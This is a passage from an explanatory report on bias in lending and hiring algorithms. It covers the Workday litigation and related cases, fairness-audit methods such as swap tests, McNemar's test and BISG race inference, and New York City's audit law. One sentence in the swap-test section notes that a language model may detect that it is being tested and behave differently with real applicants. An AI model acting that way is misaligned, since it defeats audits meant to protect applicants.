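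The study does not establish why the predictions were wrong. Scarce data is unlikely to explain the error about women, who received nearly as many of the loans as men. The permitted inputs may leave out something that affects repayment, such as having relatives who can help with money in a bad month. Such prediction errors may be common. Coots and her colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and of minority business owners, and overestimated the risk of women with poor credit.

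It also differs from the imprecision that Blattner and Nelson found in minority applicants' credit scores, because here the predictions were wrong on average for a whole group.

### A correction that the law forbids

The researchers then trained a second model that used race and sex, and its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the model without race and sex. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would have had almost no reason to suspect a problem.

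Coots and her colleagues estimate that using the second model would have lowered approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised them by about 1.5 points for women and 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Average APRs would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and barely changed for everyone else.

A lender can't lawfully make this change, because basing loan decisions on race or sex is disparate treatment. Leaving the model alone is also legally risky. Women paid more than their risk justified, and Coots and her colleagues argue that a price gap not explained by creditworthiness could count as disparate impact. The lender could look for new inputs that close the gap without revealing anyone's race or sex, but nobody knows what those inputs would be or whether lenders could collect them.

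In the recommendation-letter example, letting an algorithm use race helped students whose teachers had underrated them. In lending, it would make loans fairer to women by one standard but more expensive for Black borrowers, who already pay more than white borrowers and are more likely to default. It would also widen the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants by about four points. The correction will be favored by people who want equal prices for equal risk and opposed by those who want lending to narrow racial gaps. Better predictions would not settle that disagreement, because the groups' default rates differ.

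The platform had to estimate borrowers' race, which it could not do for about 15% of the loans, and it guessed their sex from first names. Putting borrowers in the wrong groups tends to make the groups look more alike, so the true gaps may be larger.

The loans also all came from 2019, so borrowers with three-year loans were repaying them through the pandemic, when job losses and government relief may have affected some groups more than others. A model that estimated risk accurately in 2019 could therefore seem inaccurate by 2022. Repeating the test on loans from other years and other lenders would show whether the errors persist.

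Comparing profits can't detect every kind of discrimination either. If a lender refused minority applicants at random but charged fair prices to those it accepted, its returns would be equal across groups. The applicants it wrongly refused would not appear in the data, because they never got a loan to repay.

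## 2019 to 2026: hiring software in the courts

Employers, like lenders, seldom learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. Those applicants rarely know whether a person or a program made the decision. Much of what outsiders know about bias in hiring software therefore comes from lawsuits and complaints to regulators.

Such lawsuits are still rare, although the software is common. Surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Experts cited there suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

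### From the advert to the shortlist

Software can affect who gets a job before anyone applies. An employer that advertises online chooses an audience, and the platform then picks the people within it who seem most likely to respond. Facebook let employers hide job adverts from women, or from people over a certain age, until 2019, when it agreed to stop as part of a settlement with civil rights groups.

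The platform's own choices can still skew who sees an advert. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had bought job adverts on Facebook and specified the same audience for each. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was about 75% Black. A selection-rate ratio can't detect this, because it counts only people who applied.

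Matching software extracts skills and job titles from each résumé and compares them with the job posting. It can miss a qualified person who describes the work in words that were rare in its training data, which is representation bias. Software trained on earlier hiring decisions can also learn proxies for demographic traits, as Amazon's abandoned tool may have done.

Some employers then ask applicants to take an online test or record answers on video. The vendor may first give the same test to current employees and look for answers that distinguish the best of them. Applicants who answer similarly get high scores. If managers underrated women, or if the firm employed few older people, the scores will reflect that.

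Finally, the software ranks the applicants, and the recruiter may read only the top of the list. This can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the recruiter reads the top 500 applications, about 270 will come from A and 230 from B, a B-to-A ratio of 0.85. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, about 30 will come from A and 20 from B, a ratio of 0.67.

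### An age limit in the code

The clearest case of demographic discrimination by hiring software is that of iTutorGroup, whose software used no machine learning. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and its application form had a field for date of birth. The EEOC sued the company in 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

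According to the EEOC, one applicant to iTutorGroup gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. The next day she effectively ran a swap test by submitting the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but settled in August 2023 for $365,000.

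Few cases will be this easy to prove. Here the form recorded the protected characteristic, the rule was simple, and the decision came back so quickly that the applicant could see what had changed it.

### Scoring faces on video

HireVue's software for recorded interviews used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing that the method was unproven and unfair. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in 2020. Its own research had found that, for most jobs, the images added little to the predictions it could make from an applicant's words.

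HireVue's withdrawal of the face scores does not show that they were biased, and no regulator had ruled that they were. But a feature that barely improves predictions is hard to defend against a disparate-impact claim.

HireVue continued to analyze what applicants said, which requires software to turn speech into text. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition programs and found that the programs got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The study did not test hiring software, but such transcription errors could easily cause a scoring model to give a good answer a low score.

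### Can applicants sue the vendor?

The most important case so far concerns Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in federal court in California in February 2023. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time, but he sued Workday rather than the employers.

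US employment law mainly regulates employers, employment agencies and those who act for them, and Workday argued that it was none of these. According to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not explained why the law covered Workday or identified the practice that had harmed him. She let him rewrite it, and the EEOC supported his second attempt.

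According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Lin asked both sides before a May 2024 hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know about the filter could deny any intent to discriminate. If the law did not cover vendors, applicants might then have no one to sue for deliberate discrimination.

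In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her comparison with a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discard everyone over 40, but the software's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

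Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, which left his disparate impact claims. She found it plausible that the software had caused his rejections, since there were so many and some came very quickly. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Mobley sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

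A quick reply in the middle of the night suggests automation but not bias, since a simple question about work permits or licenses could have produced it.

The number of rejections is also weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be only 0.04%. But if Mobley was applying for popular jobs and had a 2% chance at each, it would be about 13%. One person's record can't show whether the software treats two groups differently. Mobley's record was enough to avoid dismissal in 2024 because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true.

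### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom the company had "denied employment recommendations".

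Lin had to define that phrase because Workday maintained that it did not recommend anyone. Under her definition, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. People whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria do not qualify, because Workday's software then served the same role as a spreadsheet.

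One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but she left the two sides to work out which ratings would count.

Workday also objected to the size of the group. Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and it warned that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She was applying a low standard, which required Mobley only to make substantial allegations that one common policy had affected everyone. Her ruling mainly allowed him to notify the others, and Workday could ask her to reconsider once both sides had gathered more evidence.

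In July 2025 Lin extended the group to include applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had assessed. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, after the case began. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined.

### Illness as an inference

Mobley and three other named plaintiffs later expanded the case to cover sex discrimination and California law. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought this unsurprising because courts had accepted such claims for decades. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the point early.

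The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, who had not explained how the software could have detected her conditions. The next version of the complaint alleged that hiring tools can infer illness by proxy, from medical leave or from work-history patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed the amended claim to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the dispute was over procedure. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add a new theory, and Lin decided that they had it. She did not decide whether the software makes such inferences.

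In the same ruling, Lin let the claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who lived in other states and sought jobs there. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and she held that the company could be directly liable for what it does there. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

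### Learning from the people already employed

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the rest of the case as a class action. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs' central theory is that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the tools learn to favor people who resemble them. Workday disputes this.

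If the plaintiffs are right, the problem is the target the model was trained to predict, as it was at St George's. Suppose 2% of a firm's applicants but only 0.5% of its employees went to historically Black colleges. A model trained to distinguish employees from applicants will give graduates of these colleges lower scores, whether the firm turned earlier graduates away unfairly or they took better offers elsewhere.

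Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which Lin's 2024 ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, describes as an all-male, historically Black college. The name therefore reveals both his race and his sex, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used it as a sign of his race. The law firm Maynard Nexsen lists other proxies the plaintiffs allege, including years of experience as a proxy for age.

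The theory fits some of Workday's tools better than others. In his 2024 complaint, Mobley made the allegation about existing employees against Workday Assessment Connector, which Workday says only links employers to other companies' AI. The class action concerns three different features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes from Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

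None of these descriptions mentions current employees. Morehouse's name should not affect a program that only checks whether a résumé contains the skills in a posting. But the descriptions come from Workday and don't show what the models learned in training. A swap test that replaced Morehouse with a comparable college that is not historically Black could help show whether the name affects the results of Candidate Skills Match.

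Workday told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that it is not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. This answers a claim of demographic discrimination, but the plaintiffs allege proxy discrimination, which it does not address.

### Workday's reply

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. According to Workday, two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. It argues that the court would have to examine each job separately to determine what its software did.

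This argument is stronger for some employers than for others. The software in effect rejects everyone not rated "strong" if recruiters open only the applications with that rating, but it rejects no one if they read every application and ignore the ratings. Lin reasoned in 2025 that the plaintiffs could prove a disparate impact for the whole group, however much weight each employer gave the ratings. She now has to decide whether the evidence supports that.

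Workday's next point may be more damaging. The age collective includes only people whom Workday's AI assessed, and the company says there is no evidence that the AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday compared the plaintiffs' accounts of applying to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features with their accounts of applying to nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers.

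That comparison makes it hard to blame the software for any particular rejection. It is weaker evidence on whether the software is biased, because people who were hired easily had little reason to join the lawsuit. A better test would compare success rates by age. Suppose employers without the feature interviewed 20% of applicants under 40 and 16% of older ones, a ratio of 0.80, while employers with it interviewed 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.60. The lower ratio would suggest that the software was responsible, unless the employers that chose the feature already treated older people differently. Comparing each employer's results before and after it switched the feature on would help rule that out.

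Nobody has been able to run this test for age. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Graduation years could serve as a rough substitute, and Lin suggested in 2025 that they could help identify people to notify. But applicants who fear age discrimination often leave the year out, and Workday had already pointed out that some of the plaintiffs removed signs of their age from their applications.

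The evidence is missing partly because the applicant data belong to the employers that use Workday. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that the court refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' data. The court reviewed the question again in July and found that Workday's contracts bar the company from freely accessing the data. The plaintiffs would have to seek the records from the employers.

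The court also ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Neither the plaintiffs nor employers that rely on the tool can check that claim against those tests.

No court has found that Workday's software is biased. Lin will hear both of the company's requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age collective, its members will have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people would find that worthwhile over a single rejected application.

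### Eightfold and Sirius XM

The job applicants who filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California in January 2026 do not have to prove bias. They allege that Eightfold compiles profiles of applicants and scores them without adequate disclosure, in breach of the consumer-reporting laws that let people see and correct their credit files. If they succeed, applicants could gain access to the kind of records that the plaintiffs in the Workday case lack. Mills still treated the suit as live in late November 2026.

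Arshon Harper, a Black information technology worker, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan in August 2025. He alleges that it rejected him for about 150 jobs, and that its screening software used details such as his education, work history and postcode as proxies for race. Because Harper sued the employer rather than the company that made the software, he does not have to prove that a vendor acted as an employer's agent, and the defendant owns the applicant records.

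## 2021 to 2026: how a fairness audit tells the three kinds apart

An employer that keeps its applicant records and can rerun its screening software has the evidence that the plaintiffs in the Workday case have been unable to get. With that evidence, an auditor can work through three questions:

1. Does the decision change when only the signal of group membership changes?
2. Do outcomes differ between groups, and does the difference remain when the auditor compares similar applicants?
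3. Does the system make more mistakes about one group, and how many of that group's members were in its training data?

New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software in 2021, but the calculation it prescribes is much narrower than this.

### Changing only the name

For a swap test, an auditor needs a set of applications and the ability to run the software on them, but does not need to know how anyone performed in the job, or even the race or sex of the real applicants.

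In the invented test of Screen 1, the hiring screen that reacts to names, only the version with the group A name advanced in 60 of the 1,000 pairs, and only the version with the group B name advanced in 20. The usual statistic for paired yes-or-no results like these is McNemar's test:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the A version advances, and c is the number in which only the B version does. For Screen 1 the result is

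(|60 − 20| − 1)² / (60 + 20) = 39² / 80 ≈ 19.0

The formula treats each of the 80 split pairs as a coin toss. If names favored neither group, 80 tosses would give 40 heads on average, with a variance of 80 / 4 = 20. The squared distance from that average, divided by the variance, is (60 − 40)² / 20 = 20. Subtracting 1 inside the formula lowers this to 19.0, to allow for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the curve that statisticians compare them with is smooth. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 19.0 or more about once in 77,000 tests. (An exact calculation with coin tosses makes it rarer still.)

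The formula leaves out the 920 pairs in which both versions got the same answer, so the statistic can be high even when the effect is small. If a tester submitted 50,000 pairs and 1,100 of them got different answers, split 600 to 500, the statistic would be 8.9, well above 3.84. But the names would have changed the pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so an auditor should report both figures.

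An even split can also hide discrimination. If 40 pairs favored each group, the statistic would be close to zero, yet the screen might be favoring A names for warehouse jobs and B names for office jobs. The auditor can check whether the names caused the splits by running identical copies of each application. If the copies always get the same answer, the name caused every split, and the auditor should repeat the test separately for each type of job. If they often get different answers, some of the splits are noise.

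A good result shows only that the system doesn't react to the signals the tester swapped. The address, the college and the wording of the résumé are the same in both versions, so the test would miss the distance penalty in Screen 2 and the poor training data behind Screen 3. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently with real applicants.

### Comparing outcomes

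The second comparison uses decisions the system has already made. The auditor needs each applicant's result and group, but does not need to run the software. The auditor first calculates the selection-rate ratio and checks whether chance could explain it.

A raw gap mixes every possible cause together, so auditors often use regression to compare applicants who are alike in other ways. Every factor they hold constant is one they assume the employer was entitled to use, and that assumption can decide the result. In Screen 2, 54% of group A and 36% of group B passed. A regression that includes only the group finds

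pass rate = 54% − 18 points for group B

Adding distance from the workplace changes this to

pass rate = 60% − 30 points for living far away − 0 points for group B

Both equations describe the data correctly. An auditor who regards distance as a legitimate factor will report no discrimination, and one who regards it as a proxy will report a gap of 18 points. To decide which view is right, the auditor has to find out whether people with long commutes really quit more often, and whether that is equally true in both groups. More data on who passed would not answer either question. Sharma's proxy-capacity test can flag some factors for this check, although distance would have passed it at the stricter setting.

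The danger is harder to see when the factor comes from an earlier step in the same hiring process. Suppose software gives each applicant a score and recruiters follow the scores exactly. A regression that holds the score constant will show no effect of group membership, however biased the score is, because it tests only what the recruiters did afterward.

Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a job legally requires a nursing license, which 80% of applicants from A and 50% from B have. A screen that passes everyone with a license will have a ratio of 0.63, and an auditor who ignored licenses would blame the screen. Publishing the gap before and after adding each factor is best, because readers who dispute a factor can then see how much it changes the gap. New York's investigators did not do this in the Apple Card case.

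### Checking the mistakes

The auditor now needs to know what happened to people after the decision. They can then calculate, for each group, the share of qualified people the system rejected (the false negative rate) and the share of unqualified people it passed (the false positive rate). If the system gives probabilities, they can also check whether those are calibrated in each group.

Screen 3 passes half of each group but rejects 30% of the qualified people in B, compared with 10% in A. If B also makes up only a few percent of the training records, representation bias is the likely explanation. To confirm it, the developer could add records from B, retrain the model and see whether the errors fall. A count of records is not enough, because a system can also be inaccurate for a well-represented group, as the lending model rebuilt by Coots and her colleagues was for women.

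Real firms seldom have these figures for the people they reject, and judging a screen only by the people it lets through can be misleading. Interviewers using Screen 3 might conclude that it was too lenient toward B, because fewer of the B candidates they saw were qualified. They would never meet the 50 qualified people from A and the 150 from B that it rejected.

One solution is to interview a random sample of rejected applicants. Screen 3 rejects 500 people from each group. A 10% sample would be 50 people from each, of whom about 5 from A and 15 from B would be qualified. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 50 and 150 qualified people rejected. The firm would have to conduct 100 interviews, about 80 of them with unqualified people, and the estimates would be rough. Lenders can sometimes avoid such sampling by looking at how rejected applicants repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson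 did, or by applying the profit test to the loans they made.

If the recorded outcome is biased, a model that predicts it perfectly will appear to make no mistakes. An employer could check managers' grades against sales or another measure that does not depend on the manager's opinion, just as Obermeyer and colleagues compared health-care scores with patients' illnesses.

Auditors also have to be careful with small groups. If a system rejects 6 of 30 qualified people from a group, the measured false negative rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

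### Reading the results together

The combination of results usually says more than any single one:

| Swap test | Gap in pass rates | Mistakes by group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from one group do better | Any | Any | Demographic discrimination |
| Names matter, but equally in both directions | Little or none | Any | Opposite preferences in different jobs, or random scoring |
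| Names make no difference | Disappears when one input is held constant | Similar | Proxy discrimination, or a legitimate requirement |
| Names make no difference | Yes | Similar for the target, unequal on a better measure | Proxy discrimination through the target |
| Names make no difference | Little or none | More mistakes about a group with few training records | Representation bias |
| Names make no difference | Any | Predictions wrong on average for a well-represented group | The model lacks an input that matters |
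| Names make no difference | Yes | Few on any measure | Different base rates |

The third row causes the most arguments, because the same figures could come from either an unlawful proxy or a sensible job requirement. The fourth and last rows differ only in whether anyone has found a better measure of the outcome, so an auditor with only the company's own target can't tell them apart.

Unequal false positive rates are not conclusive either, because different base rates alone can produce them, as Chouldechova's formula shows. A system can also have several faults at once, so an auditor who finds that names affect its output should repeat the other checks after the developer fixes that fault.

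### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Most of these checks require knowing each person's group, but most lenders are not allowed to ask applicants about race. The standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address. Regulators used it in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether such estimates were reliable enough for cases with serious legal and financial consequences.

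Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For each racial group, multiply two numbers:

(share of people with this surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group's members who live in this area)

Then divide each result by the total for all groups. Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are only two groups. Census tables show that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighborhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 white people. Then:

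Black: 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012

White: 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

The probability that she is Black is 0.00012 / 0.00018, or 67%. If the neighborhood figures were swapped, it would be 18%. The second number in the formula is not the neighborhood's racial mix, because the surname figures already reflect differences in group size and using the mix would count them twice.

A newer version adds the first name. If hers is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability that she is Black rises from 67% to 80%.

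The method assumes that, within each racial group, surname and address are unrelated. This is often untrue, since relatives may share a surname and live near each other.

Auditors often assign each person to the most likely group and then proceed as if they knew everyone's race. Xin and his co-authors show that this mixes the groups together. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Of the people the auditor labels white, 10% are actually Black, and of those labeled Black, 30% are actually white. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the auditor will see these rates:

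Labeled white: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 60% = 78%

Labeled Black: 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 80% = 66%

The measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the ratio rises to 0.85, so a lender that fails the four-fifths test appears to pass it. The label errors hide two-fifths of the gap, even though 86% of all the labels are correct if 80% of the applicants have the white label.

The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they depend on where people live. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, where the lender approves 50% of them, and 40 live in mostly white areas, where it approves 75%. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 60%. If the method classifies only the first 60 as Black, the auditor will measure a rate of 50%. The method will count the other 40 as white, but they will barely change the 80% approval rate of the 900 white applicants. The auditor will therefore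 measure a gap of about 30 points instead of the true 20.

Xin and colleagues tested the method on records from North Carolina that combine voters' own statements of their race with car insurance prices by postcode. They found that inferred race could make the estimated gaps smaller or larger than those based on voters' own statements. The errors varied with a postcode's racial mix and its social and economic conditions, and were still related to prices after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Earlier research on mortgages also found both underestimates and overestimates.

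An auditor who has only inferred people's race should therefore report a range for the gap. Xin and his co-authors cite work by Kallus and colleagues showing that the available data are generally consistent with many different gaps, so identifying the correct one requires further assumptions. Better still, where the law allows it, a company could ask some customers to state their race and measure how often the method infers it incorrectly.

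### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Even a company that can justify a gap may lose a disparate-impact case if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative. Alternative models are often easy to produce. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the records, so training twice on the same data can produce models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. A company could train many models, discard those that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest gap.

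Skeptics object that this search has no end, because the next model might always be better. Regulators have not said how much effort is enough. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that an alternative should not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule one out.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule, first posted in December 2025. The company decides in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a smaller gap is worth. It keeps going as long as

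expected reduction in the gap from one more model > cost of one more model / value of reducing the gap by one point

If a model costs $200 to train and the company values each percentage point cut from the gap at $10,000, the company should stop training new models when it expects the next one to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points.

The expected reduction from training another model falls quickly. If the models are independent draws from the same training process, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all the previous ones is 1 in 11 after ten models and 1 in 61 after sixty. The improvements also tend to get smaller. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and his co-authors found that after about 60 models, the average gain from another model was only hundredths of a percent. For several combinations of data and model type, the gain was tiny after fewer than ten models.

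A company can't calculate the expected reduction exactly, because it doesn't know what other models its training process could produce. It also measures each model's gap on limited test data, so the smallest measured gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of eight points, and each measurement has an independent error of about one point. The smallest measured gap will be about 6.5 points.

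Hays and colleagues' method accounts for both problems. After the company trains each model, the method calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from training one more, and this limit is very likely to hold no matter when the company stops. The company could then show a court that further retraining would probably have achieved little.

However, the company chooses how much value to place on a smaller gap, and a low enough value would let it stop retraining almost at once. A court would have to decide whether that value was reasonable. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of one training process. Retraining Screen 2 a thousand times would probably produce a thousand models that penalize distance, even though the obvious alternative is a milder penalty. Retraining a model on managers' biased grades would not remove the bias in the grades.

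Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any of them, which they consider cheap enough for organizations with few resources. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. They also report that in an earlier project, changing how they trained mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and lowered borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. A retraining guarantee cannot cover changes of that kind, and they may matter more.

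### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent audit of certain hiring and promotion software every year. The city passed it in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software, but the law sets no passing score for the audit.

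*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditors' calculations. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If it scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

The median may have little to do with how employers use the scores. In the earlier example of a recruiter with a ranked list of 1,000 applicants, a New York audit would report the ratio for the top 500, which was 0.85. If the recruiter read only the top 50, the real ratio was 0.67.

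The law does not require a swap test, a comparison of similar applicants or any check on mistakes. Its formula gives these results for the invented screens:

| Screen | Fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 1 | Reacts to names | 0.92 |
| Screen 2 | Penalizes distance | 0.67 |
| Screen 3 | Rejects more qualified people from group B | 1.00 |
| Fourth screen | None, but base rates differ | 0.67 |

Two of the three faulty screens look fine, and the screen with no fault looks as bad as Screen 2. The audits also leave out age and disability, so they would not have detected iTutorGroup's age limit.

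An auditor may do more than the law requires. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules mostly let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But an auditor who receives only a spreadsheet of past results can't run a swap test.

### How few employers posted results

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates,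 so other parts of the job market may differ.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have told applicants about it by email. Employers also have wide freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its software for jobs in New York.

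The audits that employers posted looked good, with only nine of the 386 ratios below 0.80. But in interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.60 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

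Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This may still be consistent with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to be counted here. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

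Many of the results are hard to interpret. Software companies can pool data from several employers, so an audit posted on one employer's website may contain little or none of that employer's own data. Auditors can use artificial test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did. Some of those reports used random numbers as scores, so their results don't measure how the software treats anyone.

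Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from group B and half of the applicants from the group with the highest selection rate, a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If they all belonged to B, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 45 / 150 = 30%, if the tool selected none of them, to 95 / 150 = 63%, if it selected all of them. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

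Using that method, Gerchick and her colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share falls to 28%.

### The comptroller's review

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. The city relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called its 311 helpline to report a problem with hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's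 staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and did not find out why. One reason may be that applicants seldom know whether an employer has used software that the law covers. The department also made little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it assess the tools. Gerchick and her colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025.

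Enforcement may become stricter. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But stricter enforcement would mainly produce more audits that miss the same things.

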